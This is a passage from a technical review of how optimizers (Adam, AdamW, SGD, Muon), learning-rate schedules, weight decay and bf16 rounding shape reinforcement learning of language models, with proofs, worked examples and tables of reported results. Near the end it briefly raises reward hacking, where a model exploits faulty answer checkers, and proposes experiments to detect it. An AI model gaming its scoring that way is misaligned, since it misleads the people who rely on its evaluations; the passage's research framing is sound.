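The experiments also do not show whether the timing of the decay matters or only how far the weights move in total. Over 1,000 steps, the rule with an interval of 204 has an average rate of $4\times10^{-7}$. A run at that constant rate would test this, but Zhang and colleagues tried only $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-7}$ as constant rates.

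A later paper used the rule as a baseline under harsher conditions. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, generated answers with 8-bit numbers, which makes the mismatch larger. They set the interval to 234 steps for a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model and 249 for a 1.7-billion-weight one. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests was:

| Method | 4 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights |
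|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42% | 50.86% |
| GRPO with the halving rule | 65.66% | 52.23% |
| Liang and colleagues' method | 66.71% | 53.97% |

The rule beat plain GRPO by more than a point on both models, but both runs that used it still collapsed or deteriorated sharply after peaking. Halving the learning rate on this timetable therefore doesn't always prevent these declines, though this doesn't refute the original result, since the models, data and number format all differed.

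Liang and colleagues' own method corrects for the mismatch and then tests each update on held-out problems. If the test suggests that the improvement will not carry over to the program that generates the answers, the method restores the previous weights and optimizer state. The advantages in that batch then have no effect, as if the learning rate had been zero for that step.

At least in this setting, moving the weights less by skipping updates was not enough to keep training stable, and it mattered which batches the training code rejected. Random rejection threw out 67% of updates and the run still collapsed. The test, used without the mismatch correction, threw out 53.5% and the run stayed stable.

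### Weight decay as forgetting

A schedule affects an advantage when the update happens. Weight decay acts on the result afterwards, because AdamW shrinks every weight by the fraction $\eta_t\lambda$ at each step, where $\lambda$ is the decay setting. If nothing else changed the weight, the share of an old push left after many steps would be about

$$\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_t \eta_t\Big).$$

*LLMs Can Learn to Reason Via Off-Policy RL* (2026), Zhang and colleagues, and Mukherjee and colleagues in their AdamW runs all used a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a weight decay of 0.01. These settings shrink each weight by one part in $10^8$ per step, or one part in 100,000 over 1,000 steps. Decay would take 69 million steps to remove half of a push. A weight of 0.02 would lose $2\times10^{-7}$ over 1,000 steps, about the size of a single typical update in the AdamW runs that Ruan and colleagues measured.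 *ProofVerifier* used a decay of 0.1 and half the learning rate, which makes the effect five times larger but still negligible.

Weight decay shrinks old updates faster in pretraining because learning rates are much higher. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) used a rate of $10^{-6}$ for GRPO but a peak of $4\times10^{-4}$ for pretraining a model with a billion weights. At that peak rate, a weight decay of 0.1 would halve an old update's contribution to the weights in about 17,000 steps. Weight decay would also noticeably shrink old updates in reinforcement learning at such rates, or over millions of steps.

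The effect of weight decay depends on which weights it shrinks. In ordinary training it shrinks the model's own weights, so it erodes what the model learned in pretraining in the same proportion as what it learned from rewards. With LoRA it shrinks $A$ and $B$, which pulls the model back towards its starting point, and the correction $BA$ fades twice as fast as either matrix.

Changing optimizers can also make weight decay large by accident. If someone switched from AdamW to SGD at Mukherjee and colleagues' learning rate of 0.1 and left the decay at 0.01, each step would shrink every weight by a thousandth, and a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 700 steps.

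## Can the optimizer push against what the rewards favour?

Adam can change the direction a weight moves, as well as the distance. A weight can drift steadily downwards under Adam even though raising it would increase the expected reward. Mathematicians have proved that this can happen, but it requires rare, large gradients whose effect on Adam's divisor fades quickly. It seems that nobody has directly demonstrated it in policy-gradient training.

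A reversal here means that the weights move, on average over many batches, against what the rewards favour. This excludes a single update that lowers the expected reward by bad luck, which can happen under any optimizer, and a single sample that is outweighed by the rest of its batch.

### Williams's theorem

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a large class of algorithms never pushes the wrong way on average. He called them REINFORCE algorithms, an acronym for "REward Increment = Nonnegative Factor × Offset Reinforcement × Characteristic Eligibility". As a formula, the change in weight $j$ is

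$$\Delta w_j = \alpha_j\,(r-b_j)\,\frac{\partial \log\pi}{\partial w_j}.$$

The nonnegative factor $\alpha_j$ is a learning rate. The offset reinforcement, the reward $r$ minus a baseline $b_j$, is an estimate of the advantage. The characteristic eligibility is the weight's entry in the log-probability gradient.

The learning rate may differ from weight to weight and change over time, but it must not be negative and may depend only on the weights and the step number. The baseline must be independent of the sampled action, given the weights and the input. Under these conditions, the average change in weight $j$ is $\alpha_j\,\partial J/\partial w_j$, where $J$ is the expected reward. The inner product of the average update with the gradient of $J$ is then

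$$\sum_j \alpha_j\left(\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_j}\right)^2 \ge 0.$$

Every term is a square times a nonnegative number, so the sum cannot be negative, and unequal learning rates alone cannot cause a reversal. Suppose the expected reward has slopes of 3 and −1 in two weights, and their learning rates are 0.01 and 1. The average update is then 0.03 and −1, which points in a very different direction from the gradient, but its inner product with the gradient is still positive, at $0.09 + 1 = 1.09$. Williams proved the same result for episodes of many steps with one reward at the end, as when a language model gets a score for a finished answer.

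The theorem does not guarantee that training ends well. Williams discusses a simple REINFORCE algorithm with two actions that always settles on one of them. On average it always moves towards the better action, but it can still settle on the worse one. He compares this to a biased random walk that stops at either of two barriers. If each step goes the right way with probability 0.6 and each barrier is three steps from the start, the walk ends at the wrong one 23% of the time.

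### The condition that Adam breaks

Adam's counterpart to $\alpha_j$ is the learning rate divided by $\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\varepsilon$. This factor is never negative, but $\hat v_j$ includes the square of the current gradient, which depends on the actions the policy just sampled. A batch with a large gradient therefore gets a smaller factor than a batch with a small one. If the large gradients mostly point up and the small ones mostly point down, Adam weights the downward pushes more heavily. Norm clipping breaks the same condition, because its factor also depends on the current batch.

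Adam's factor also depends on earlier gradients, which Williams's wording excludes too. That dependence matters less, because the earlier gradients are already fixed when the policy samples its next actions. If Adam had no momentum and used the value of $v$ from before the current batch, the argument for the theorem would still hold at each step. Momentum also departs from Williams's formula, because it applies gradients computed at earlier weights.

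### The counterexample

*On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) showed that the dependence on the current gradient can ruin a whole run. The paper's example minimizes a loss, but the signs are flipped here to make it easier to compare with rewards. A single weight can take any value from −1 to 1. Its gradient is $+C$ at one step and −1 at each of the next two, repeating forever. If $C$ is larger than 2, the three gradients add up to a positive number, so the best value is 1.

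Reddi and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$ and proved that Adam takes the weight to −1, the worst value available. With $C = 3$, $\beta_2$ is 0.1, so old gradients almost immediately stop affecting the step size. If the learning rate is constant, then once the pattern has settled, the large gradient raises the weight by 1.05 learning rates and the two small gradients lower it by 0.76 and 0.97. Each cycle moves the weight down by 0.68 learning rates, whereas SGD would move it up.

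*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* points out that Adam becomes SignSGD when both $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are zero. Every nonzero gradient then moves the weight by exactly the learning rate, so over many batches the weight moves in the direction most of them push it, however large the gradients from the others are.

A $\beta_2$ of 0.1 is far below anything people use, but Reddi and colleagues also ran a simulation with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The gradient was 1,010 once every 101 steps and 10 in the opposite direction at the other 100 steps. Adam again ended at the worst point, and it also did so when the large gradient came at random, with a probability of 1% at each step.

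They proved that for any fixed $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, which includes the usual settings, there is a problem of this kind on which Adam fails to converge to the optimum. No fixed $\varepsilon$ prevents this in general. They also found an error in Kingma and Ba's original convergence proof, which assumed that Adam's effective learning rate never rises.

### A rare success against many small failures

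The same thing could happen with advantages. Suppose a rare successful answer gives one weight a gradient of +10 once every 20 steps. On each of the other 19 steps, the batch pushes the weight down with a gradient of −0.4. The gradients add up to +2.4 over the 20 steps, so the rewards favour raising the weight.

The table gives Adam's movement over one cycle, in learning rates, after the pattern has settled. It assumes no momentum and a negligible $\varepsilon$.

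| $\beta_2$ | Movement from the success | Movement from the other 19 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.00 | −19.00 | −18.00 |
| 0.9 | +2.95 | −3.87 | −0.93 |
| 0.95 | +3.55 | −3.49 | +0.06 |
| 0.999 | +4.39 | −3.35 | +1.04 |

At $\beta_2 = 0.9$, the success raises Adam's divisor to 3.4 on the step where it occurs. The divisor then falls to 1.3 by the end of the cycle, so Adam multiplies the last small gradient by a factor about two and a half times as large as the one it applied to the success. At $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the divisor stays near 2.3 throughout, so Adam scales all 20 gradients almost equally and the total has the right sign.

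The total in this example also depends heavily on Adam including the current gradient in the divisor. If Adam divided each gradient by the previous step's $\sqrt{v}$, the total at $\beta_2 = 0.9$ would be +4.0 instead of −0.93, but each success would cause a jump of 7.7 learning rates.

As a rough rule, the second moment's memory has to be much longer than the typical gap between rare large gradients. It lasts about $1/(1-\beta_2)$ steps, which is 10 at $\beta_2 = 0.9$, 20 at 0.95 and 1,000 at 0.999. The gap in this example is 20 steps, and the direction flips at a memory of just under 20. In the simulation by Reddi and colleagues, the memory was 100 steps and the gap was 101.

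Momentum helps in this example because, with $\beta_1 = 0.9$, Adam applies most of the success's gradient over the following steps, while the divisor is already falling. The total at $\beta_2 = 0.9$ then becomes +0.38. But Adam can still move the weight in the wrong direction when the success is less valuable. If the success's gradient is 8 instead of 10, the gradients add up to +0.4 per cycle, but with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, a common pair for pretraining language models, Adam moves the weight by −0.14. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, it moves the weight by +0.21.

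The memory must therefore be longer when the opposing pushes nearly balance. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* proves that no fixed setting works for every such case. For any $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ below 1, Adam moves in the wrong direction on a three-step gradient pattern of $2+\delta$, −1 and −1 if $\delta$ is small enough. The proof also covers AdamW and Muon, and a version for Adam covers gradients that arrive in random order.

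Without momentum, the reversal requires $\delta$ to be below about 0.04 at $\beta_2 = 0.95$ and below 0.001 at $\beta_2 = 0.999$. At the higher setting, the two sides have to be almost exactly tied, so a reversal reduces reward only slightly per step, though the losses can accumulate over a long run.

### Fixes such as AMSGrad

Reddi and colleagues proposed AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest value that $v$ has reached so far. In the example with a success of 10, no momentum and $\beta_2 = 0.9$, the divisor would stay at 3.4, and the weight would rise by 0.71 times the learning rate per cycle. AMSGrad reached the best point in their simulation. But one unusually large gradient can permanently shorten later steps on that weight.

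They also proposed raising $\beta_2$ during training, for example to $1-1/t$ at step $t$, which makes $v$ a plain average of all squared gradients so far. Ordinary Adam with $\beta_2 = 0.999$ already comes close to this in runs of a few hundred updates.

Tran and Le (2019) found a flaw in AMSGrad's convergence proof and offered a new proof and a modified algorithm in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs a simple problem on which AMSGrad converges to a local maximum of the loss. Adam has weaker guarantees than AMSGrad but remains more widely used, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited*.

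### Why large batches make reversal less likely

The counterexamples rely on choosing the problem after fixing Adam's settings. *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* points out that engineers usually tune the settings for a problem they already have. For a fixed problem, under its assumptions, the paper proves that Adam converges if $\beta_2$ is above a threshold and $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, though in general only to a region around the points where the gradient is zero. The threshold falls as batches get larger, so the paper recommends raising $\beta_2$ when batches are small.

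The paper also reports tests of 2,500 combinations of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ on two standard image-classification datasets. With a high $\beta_2$, the error was low for almost every $\beta_1$. In one region where both settings were low, the error was 1.4 times as large. These tests used labelled images, so they show little about rare rewards.

Larger batches help because they average rare and common outcomes before Adam processes the gradient. Suppose the +10 and −0.4 in the earlier example come from single answers, and each answer has a 5% chance of success. With one answer per batch, 95% of batches push the weight down. With 64 answers per batch, only 37% do, and with 256 answers about 17%. At both larger sizes, most batches push the weight up, as the rewards favour, so even SignSGD would raise it.

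This protection depends on how rare the success is. With batches of 1,024 answers, a success that occurs once in 20,000 answers would again appear in only about one batch in 20, and the memory of the second moment would matter as before.

GRPO gives the rare success some further protection, because questions on which every answer fails don't push against it. Any opposing push has to come from other questions, from failures in the same group as a success, or from extra terms in the loss.

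Dereich, Do and colleagues (2025), in *Adam symmetry theorem*, worked out how the remaining error depends on the batch in simple problems where the loss is the squared distance between the weights and a random data point. SGD finds the best weights if the learning rate falls at a suitable pace, but Adam does so for every batch size only if the data are symmetrically distributed. When the data take just two values, both must be equally likely, so data in which success is rare don't meet this condition.

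For a broader class of bowl-shaped problems, and if the weights stay bounded, they show that for large enough batches Adam's error is at most

$$c_0\,\frac{1-\beta_2}{M} + c_1\sqrt{\eta},$$

where $M$ is the batch size, $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. SGD has only the second term, which comes from ordinary noise. Treating the constants as equal, Dereich and colleagues calculate that with 32 samples and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, the extra term dominates only at learning rates below about $2.4\times10^{-6}$.

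Reinforcement learning on language models often uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, which is below that crossover. But its batches are also larger, and with 1,024 independent samples the crossover falls to about $2.4\times10^{-9}$ by the same calculation. This is only a rough guide, because several answers to one question are not independent samples, the constants are unknown, and a language model's loss is not bowl-shaped.

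### Evidence from policy-gradient training

Published experiments have examined related effects but have not shown an optimizer pushing against what the rewards favour. *Retry Policy Gradients in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026) studies a method that deliberately shrinks the policy gradient as the retry parameter increases. In a small test with a known best action, Adam's default $\varepsilon$ of $10^{-8}$ weakened this shrinking, which the paper warns can make the policy lose its randomness faster. The paper does not report that Adam reversed the direction of the updates.

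A policy can get worse without Adam, so a decline during training is not evidence of reversal by Adam either. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) used plain SGD to train agents to bid in repeated auctions. The bids started safely above the level needed to win. In several settings the agents improved for a while, then began bidding too low and stayed at almost zero reward. Without a baseline, an agent that loses every auction gets zero reward and therefore a policy gradient of zero, so it has no signal to bid higher.

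One of their remedies rescaled the whole gradient to a nearly constant length at every step. Like Adam's division, this makes the learning rate depend on the current gradient and breaks Williams's condition. REINFORCE agents trained this way still kept a high reward in all three runs at every setting tested. Breaking the condition removes the guarantee but doesn't mean training will go wrong, and limiting the size of updates can matter more than meeting the condition.

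The direction can also be wrong before the optimizer acts. Kumar and colleagues examined one collapse in an agent with a learned value estimate and found errors large enough to make worse bids look better. Osband (2026) argues in *Delightful Policy Gradient* that a rare action with a negative advantage can badly distort the policy gradient for a single prompt.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can have a similar effect across questions. With rewards of 0 or 1 and large groups, it multiplies each question's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, where $p$ is the model's success rate on that question. This factor is 2 for a question the model solves half the time and 4.6 for one it solves 5% of the time. Suppose the slope of the success rate with respect to some weight is 3 on the easier question and −2 on the harder one. Raising the weight slightly would increase the average reward, but GRPO's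 gradient, summed over the two questions, is $2 \times 3 - 4.6 \times 2 = -3.2$. Even SGD would lower the weight, so an update can go against the average reward without Adam.

To show that Adam causes a reversal, researchers would have to estimate the gradient of expected reward from a very large sample and compare it with Adam's average movement over many batches. They would also need to look at the whole network, because an update can reverse some weights and still raise the expected reward overall. Each weight counts in Williams's inner product in proportion to its average gradient. If one weight has an average gradient of 3 and rises by one learning rate, while another has an average gradient of 0.12 and falls by 0.05 of a learning rate, the inner product is still about 2.99 times the learning rate. With long memory, the weights most prone to reversal contribute little to the sum because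 their upward and downward pushes nearly balance.

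## Does the choice of optimizer change what a language model learns from the same rewards?

Plain SGD and AdamW have produced language models with similar test scores from the same rewards, but changed the weights by very different amounts. Muon has beaten AdamW on some tasks, but it took larger steps. There is much less evidence on whether the optimizer changes how a model behaves outside these tests.

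### AdamW and SGD on the same problems

Mukherjee and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 35,000 mathematics problems, using AdamW, SGD, SGD with momentum, and RMSProp (AdamW without momentum). The table gives average percent accuracy on six tests with two limits on answer length.

| Model and limit in tokens | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3K | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
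| Qwen3-8B, 8K | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3K | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8K | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3K | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8K | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD beat AdamW in five of the six rows, mostly by small margins. One more correct answer on either of the two AIME tests raises the average by 0.56 points, so SGD's half-point lead on Qwen3-8B at 8K amounts to about one problem.

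The largest gap was in programming. After training on programming problems, Qwen3-1.7B solved 50.5% of test problems per attempt with SGD and 41.8% with AdamW, averaged over four tests at a 4K limit. With ten attempts at each problem, it solved 61.2% and 59.6%. SGD seems mainly to have made the model more reliable on problems that the AdamW version could also solve occasionally.

Other results favour AdamW. In a longer run of 500 steps, on tasks that became harder as the model improved, AdamW scored 64.5 and SGD 63.0 at a 16K limit. The researchers call the two optimizers' results with PPO comparable, but on AMC, another mathematics competition, Qwen3-1.7B scored 43.4 with AdamW and 37.4 with SGD.

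The comparison may also favour SGD because the researchers tried five learning rates for it on Qwen3-8B, but used $10^{-6}$ for AdamW throughout and report no search. The table of scores has no error bars. The results are good evidence that SGD can match AdamW at a commonly used setting, but weak evidence that it is better.

### How many weights changed

The researchers also compared the weights before and after training, and counted a weight as changed if it had moved by more than $10^{-5}$.

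| Training | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, GRPO, mathematics | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, mathematics | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, programming | 8.0% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, GRPO, 500-step run | 13.3% | 0.16% |
| Qwen3-8B, PPO | 12.1% | 0.08% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, PPO | 11.0% | 0.02% |

On Qwen3-8B, AdamW changed about 700 million weights and SGD changed about 800,000, but the two models scored nearly the same. SGD changed far fewer weights in every layer. RMSProp changed 13.5% of the weights and SGD with momentum changed 0.01%, so the difference comes from dividing by the second moment, not from momentum.

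### How rounding hides small updates

Part of the explanation is rounding. The bfloat16 format has only 128 evenly spaced values between one power of two and the next. Near 0.01, neighbouring values are about $6\times10^{-5}$ apart, and a full AdamW step at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ is about sixty times smaller. If the 16-bit number is the only copy of the weight, the result of adding the step rounds back to the old value. A thousand such steps in the same direction would leave the weight unchanged, even if every advantage behind them was large. At this learning rate, only weights smaller than about 0.0005 in magnitude could move.

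With a 32-bit master copy, rounding delays such updates instead of erasing them. A 16-bit weight of 0.01 changes after 31 full steps in the same direction, when their total passes the midpoint between two storable values. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) cites a robot-control model that scored 10 when trained entirely in bfloat16 and 90 with higher-precision weights.

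Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how many weights change at each step of GRPO training. They used AdamW-style updates with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-6}$ on five models with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. About 99% of the weights had a nonzero gradient at each step, yet about 99% of the 16-bit weights stayed the same. With a 32-bit master copy, more than 99.4% of the 16-bit weights in a 1.5-billion-weight model still stayed the same, because few weights cross a midpoint between neighboring 16-bit values in any one step.

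These small changes were enough for the model to learn. In a live system, Miahi and Belilovsky sent only the changed 16-bit weights to the machines that generated answers. The updates averaged 108 megabytes, compared with 14 gigabytes for the full model, and accuracy on math problems rose by 50 percentage points.

### Why AdamW changes more weights than SGD

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that AdamW enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise suppress. But they appear to have kept 32-bit master weights, so those updates were probably not lost. The 9% figure for AdamW is further evidence that they did. Miahi and Belilovsky found that only about 5% of weights in similar models were smaller than roughly 0.001, so a run with 16-bit weights alone could hardly have changed 9% of them.

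If the master copy kept every update, an unchanged 16-bit weight means that the total movement was too small to cross a midpoint. A rough calculation shows how easily this could produce the measured gap. Suppose each weight's gradients are independent noise. Over 270 AdamW steps at $10^{-6}$, a weight would typically drift by about

$$10^{-6}\times\sqrt{270} \approx 1.6\times10^{-5}.$$

A weight of 0.01 has to move $3\times10^{-5}$ to cross a midpoint, and it has about a 6% chance of ending that far from where it started. The chance is 35% for a weight of 0.005 and 0.02% for a weight of 0.02. Noise alone could therefore change about as many weights as AdamW did.

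Mukherjee and colleagues' effective learning rates imply typical gradients that would make weights drift by only $7\times10^{-7}$ to $7\times10^{-6}$ under SGD at a learning rate of 0.1. Fewer than one in ten thousand weights near 0.01 would cross a midpoint. This is close to the measured share, although the calculation ignores any consistent push from the rewards.

Many of AdamW's changes may be noise, so the number of changed weights is a poor measure of how much a model learned. The number for SGD also depends on the learning rate. On Qwen3-8B, SGD reached a similar reward at a rate of 1, where the same noise would move weights ten times as far and push a much larger share of them across a midpoint. The paper doesn't report the share of weights that changed at that rate. If that share was large, the 0.01% figure would be due to the lower learning rate, not a general property of SGD.

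The $10^{-5}$ threshold adds a smaller uncertainty. For weights below about 0.002 in magnitude, neighbouring bfloat16 values are less than $10^{-5}$ apart, so a weight can change without being counted. Small updates move these weights most easily, so the table somewhat understates the changes.

### Weights that look unchanged can still affect behaviour

The 16-bit copy matters because it usually generates the answers during training. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, trained Qwen3-1.7B with AdamW at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Only 0.4% to 0.5% of the weights in the 16-bit copy changed at each step, and they estimate that this copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the master weights. An advantage can therefore change the master weights many steps before it affects the answers used to compute later advantages.

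One experiment tested a model on 64 logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars. After a single training step with 32-bit weights, accuracy rose from 17% to 84%. With the rounded copy of the weights, it was still only 19% after three steps. The 32-bit result probably describes the run's first step, when Adam moves nearly every weight by a full learning rate. Each movement was tiny, but together they produced the large rise in accuracy.

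The two copies can also diverge later. After 99 steps of training on programming problems, the 16-bit copy solved 59.8% of a test set and the master copy solved 9.1%. Both came from the same rewards and optimizer steps. A count based on 16-bit weights would not have shown whatever made the master copy so much worse.

Gao and Gao replaced ordinary rounding with stochastic rounding. If a master weight lies 30% of the way from one storable value to the next, the code rounds it up with 30% probability, so the weights in the answering copy match the master weights on average. They also computed the gradient on the exact copy that generated the answers. Without this second change, stochastic rounding made training collapse in some runs.

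In 25 matched comparisons, the full method scored more than one point higher in 18, about the same in 6 and lower in one. The lower score was on a task called list functions. By step 29, the model with stochastic rounding had stopped writing out its reasoning and gave bare answers with a median length of 13 characters. It reached 52.3% accuracy, while the model with ordinary rounding kept writing derivations of about 600 tokens and reached 66.8%.

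Gao and Gao then sent a running average of the master weights to the answering copy, again with stochastic rounding. The derivations came back, and accuracy reached 70.7% and 70.9% in two runs. They conclude that the lag from ordinary rounding can help by stopping the policy from committing early to whatever the current rewards favour. The task's reward and the optimizer were the same in all these runs, so changing how updates reached the policy was enough to change its style of answering. Their models had at most 4 billion weights, and many settings had only one run, so it is unclear how common such changes are.

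### Muon and AdamW on household tasks

Muon gives the patterns in a weight matrix's update nearly equal strength, which changes the update's direction as well as its size. Ruan and colleagues compared it with AdamW in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which the model takes up to 50 actions and is rewarded mainly for finishing the task. They computed advantages in three ways: GRPO, which scores the whole attempt; GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same situation; and GraphGPO, which uses the distance to the goal.

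The researchers first tested how AdamW's learning rate affected its results. The table shows the half-billion-weight model's average success rate near the end of training.

| AdamW learning rate | GiGPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{-6}$ | 34.5% | 10.5% |
| $3\times10^{-6}$ | 28.2% | 8.7% |
| $5\times10^{-6}$ | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The lowest learning rate had the best average, so the AdamW baseline was not an obviously bad choice. But results at $3\times10^{-6}$ varied widely, from 2.6% to 62.8% under GiGPO.

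Over five random seeds per setting, Muon with a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$ improved late success by 11 percentage points under GRPO, 24 under GiGPO and 11 under GraphGPO, though the 95% confidence interval for GRPO included zero. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, the gains were 10, 3 and 12 points, respectively.

Muon had less room to improve results in larger models. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, it raised late success under GRPO from 59.8% to 81.3%, but under GiGPO both optimizers exceeded 90%. In a model with 3 billion weights trained with GraphGPO, AdamW at $3\times10^{-6}$ reached 94.0% and Muon reached 93.6%, and their averages over the whole run were almost the same.

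### Is Muon's advantage just a larger step?

The learning rates of Muon and AdamW are not directly comparable, so Ruan and colleagues measured how much each optimizer changed the weights. In a short test with matched settings, Muon's updates to the hidden matrices at the high learning rate were 3.53 times as large as AdamW's. They then scaled Muon's updates down and trained for the full 200 steps. The success rate late in training was 25.5% with the smaller Muon updates, 38.4% with AdamW and 65.6% with standard Muon.

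The shape of Muon's updates was therefore not enough to produce the gain when the updates were scaled down to roughly AdamW's size. A larger step alone does not seem to be enough either, because tripling AdamW's learning rate lowered its average success. The most natural reading is that Muon made a larger step usable, which is also how the researchers describe it. The control is imperfect because the scaled-down updates were about 20% smaller than AdamW's, and the scaling also changed how the weight change was divided among the layers.

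Rounding could also be part of the reason. Larger updates move weights past the midpoints between adjacent 16-bit values sooner, so they reach a 16-bit answering copy faster. When Gao and Gao used Muon at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ with ordinary rounding, the answering copy barely changed for the first 20 steps. Repeating the size-matched comparison with unrounded weights would show whether the small Muon updates were themselves worse or did badly because rounding delayed them.

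Other work suggests that Muon will not always help. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (2026) argues that in RLVR the strongest few patterns in an update carry the useful signal, while the many weak ones that Muon amplifies are mostly noise. The paper proposes Pion, which keeps the strong patterns near full strength and shrinks the weak ones towards zero. Hopper, an optimizer that Wei described in 2026, normalizes the gradients by their variance and uses one round of Newton–Schulz iteration instead of five. Ruan and colleagues tested neither Pion nor Hopper, so their results do not show whether either would keep Muon's gains in ALFWorld.

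### Does the effect depend on which actions get the credit?

If an optimizer strengthens weak patterns, its value might depend on how accurately the advantages assign credit to individual actions. Ruan and colleagues tested this under GiGPO by switching its action-level part on and off. The advantage is

$$A = A^{\text{episode}} + \omega A^{\text{step}},$$

where $A^{\text{episode}}$ scores the whole attempt and $A^{\text{step}}$ compares actions taken from the same situation. Setting $\omega$ to 0 removes the second part. In three matched comparisons, Muon's lead over AdamW in late success was:

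| Comparison | Without action-level credit | With action-level credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.0 points | 25.5 points |
| 2 | 1.8 points | 3.1 points |
| 3 | −0.9 points | 27.2 points |

Action-level credit helped both optimizers, and the paper calls the interaction between optimizer and credit setting limited. That fits the first two comparisons, where the credit setting changed Muon's lead by less than four points, but in the third it changed the lead by 28 points. Three comparisons are too few to tell whether the larger change was due to chance, so the optimizer and credit setting may still interact strongly in some runs.

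### Behaviour outside the training task

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested their mathematics-trained models on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and neither optimizer had a consistent advantage in generalization. SGD matched or beat AdamW in all six comparisons. Its largest lead, 31.8% to 21.2%, is hard to interpret because random guessing on these four-choice questions would score 25%, and the 3K limit may have cut off many answers. After the 500-step run, however, AdamW led 47.5% to 41.1% at the 16K limit.

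Supervised fine-tuning provides clearer evidence that optimizers affect behaviour outside the training task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pretrained small GPT-2 models with AdamW or Muon and then fine-tuned them on mathematics, instructions or code. They measured forgetting by how much worse the models became at predicting ordinary web text. For the same level of new skill, models forgot least when fine-tuned with the optimizer used in pretraining. Models fine-tuned with SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but forgot significantly more.

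Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that changing so few weights may help explain why reinforcement learning causes little forgetting. But Liu and colleagues found that SGD caused more forgetting, at least in supervised training. They did not report how many weights SGD changed, so both could be right. Measuring forgetting in the models that Mukherjee and colleagues trained with SGD and AdamW would show whether SGD also causes more forgetting in RLVR.

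Neither Mukherjee and colleagues nor Ruan and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimizer affects reward hacking, in which a model exploits faults in how its work is scored. Ordinary test scores can't show whether it does. A model that has learned to solve problems and one that has learned to produce whatever the answer checker accepts earn the same rewards and test scores as long as the checker is right. Only tasks where the checker accepts a wrong answer or rejects a correct one can reveal the difference.

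A useful experiment would train the same starting model on the same rewards with several optimizers, using several random seeds for each, and test the resulting models on tasks with faulty checkers. Scores of 70.0 for SGD and 69.5 for AdamW show that very different weight changes can produce similar accuracy, but they don't show whether the two models would behave similarly when a checker is faulty.

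## Is "reinforcement" still one definite quantity?

In psychology, a consequence reinforces a behaviour if it makes that behaviour more likely in future. Food reinforces lever-pressing if a rat presses the lever more often because pressing it brought food. The definition therefore requires the consequence to cause a change in behaviour.

Researchers also use the word "reinforcement" for trained networks. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the reinforcement of an action in a given situation as a steady rise in its probability, $\pi(a \mid s)$. But "reinforcement" could refer to several quantities in a training run, and gradient clipping, Adam and the learning-rate schedule affect them differently.

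### Five candidates

1. The advantage, $A_i$. Williams's acronym uses the word in roughly this sense, since his "offset reinforcement" is the reward minus a baseline.
2. The gradient term, $A_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$, which is what the sample adds to the policy gradient.
3. The weight share, $\Delta_{ij}$, which is the part of the actual change in each weight $j$ that comes from sample $i$.
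4. The log-probability change, which is how much more or less likely the sampled action is immediately after the update.
5. The leave-one-out effect, which is the difference between the final policy and the policy that training would have produced without the sample.

The advantage and the gradient term describe the optimizer's input, and the weight share describes its output. Only the log-probability change and the leave-one-out effect describe behaviour, as the psychological definition of reinforcement requires.

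If a run consisted of one small SGD step on one sample, all five would be proportional to the advantage, so nobody would need to distinguish them.

### The change in an action's log-probability

For a small update, the change in an action's log-probability is roughly the change in each weight times the slope $s_{ij}$ for that weight, added up over all weights. With Adam this gives

$$\Delta\log\pi(a_i \mid s_i) \approx \eta_t \sum_j s_{ij}\,\frac{\hat m_j}{\sqrt{\hat v_j}+\varepsilon},$$

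leaving out weight decay and rounding. In words, it is the learning rate times the inner product of the action's log-probability gradient with Adam's rescaled momentum.

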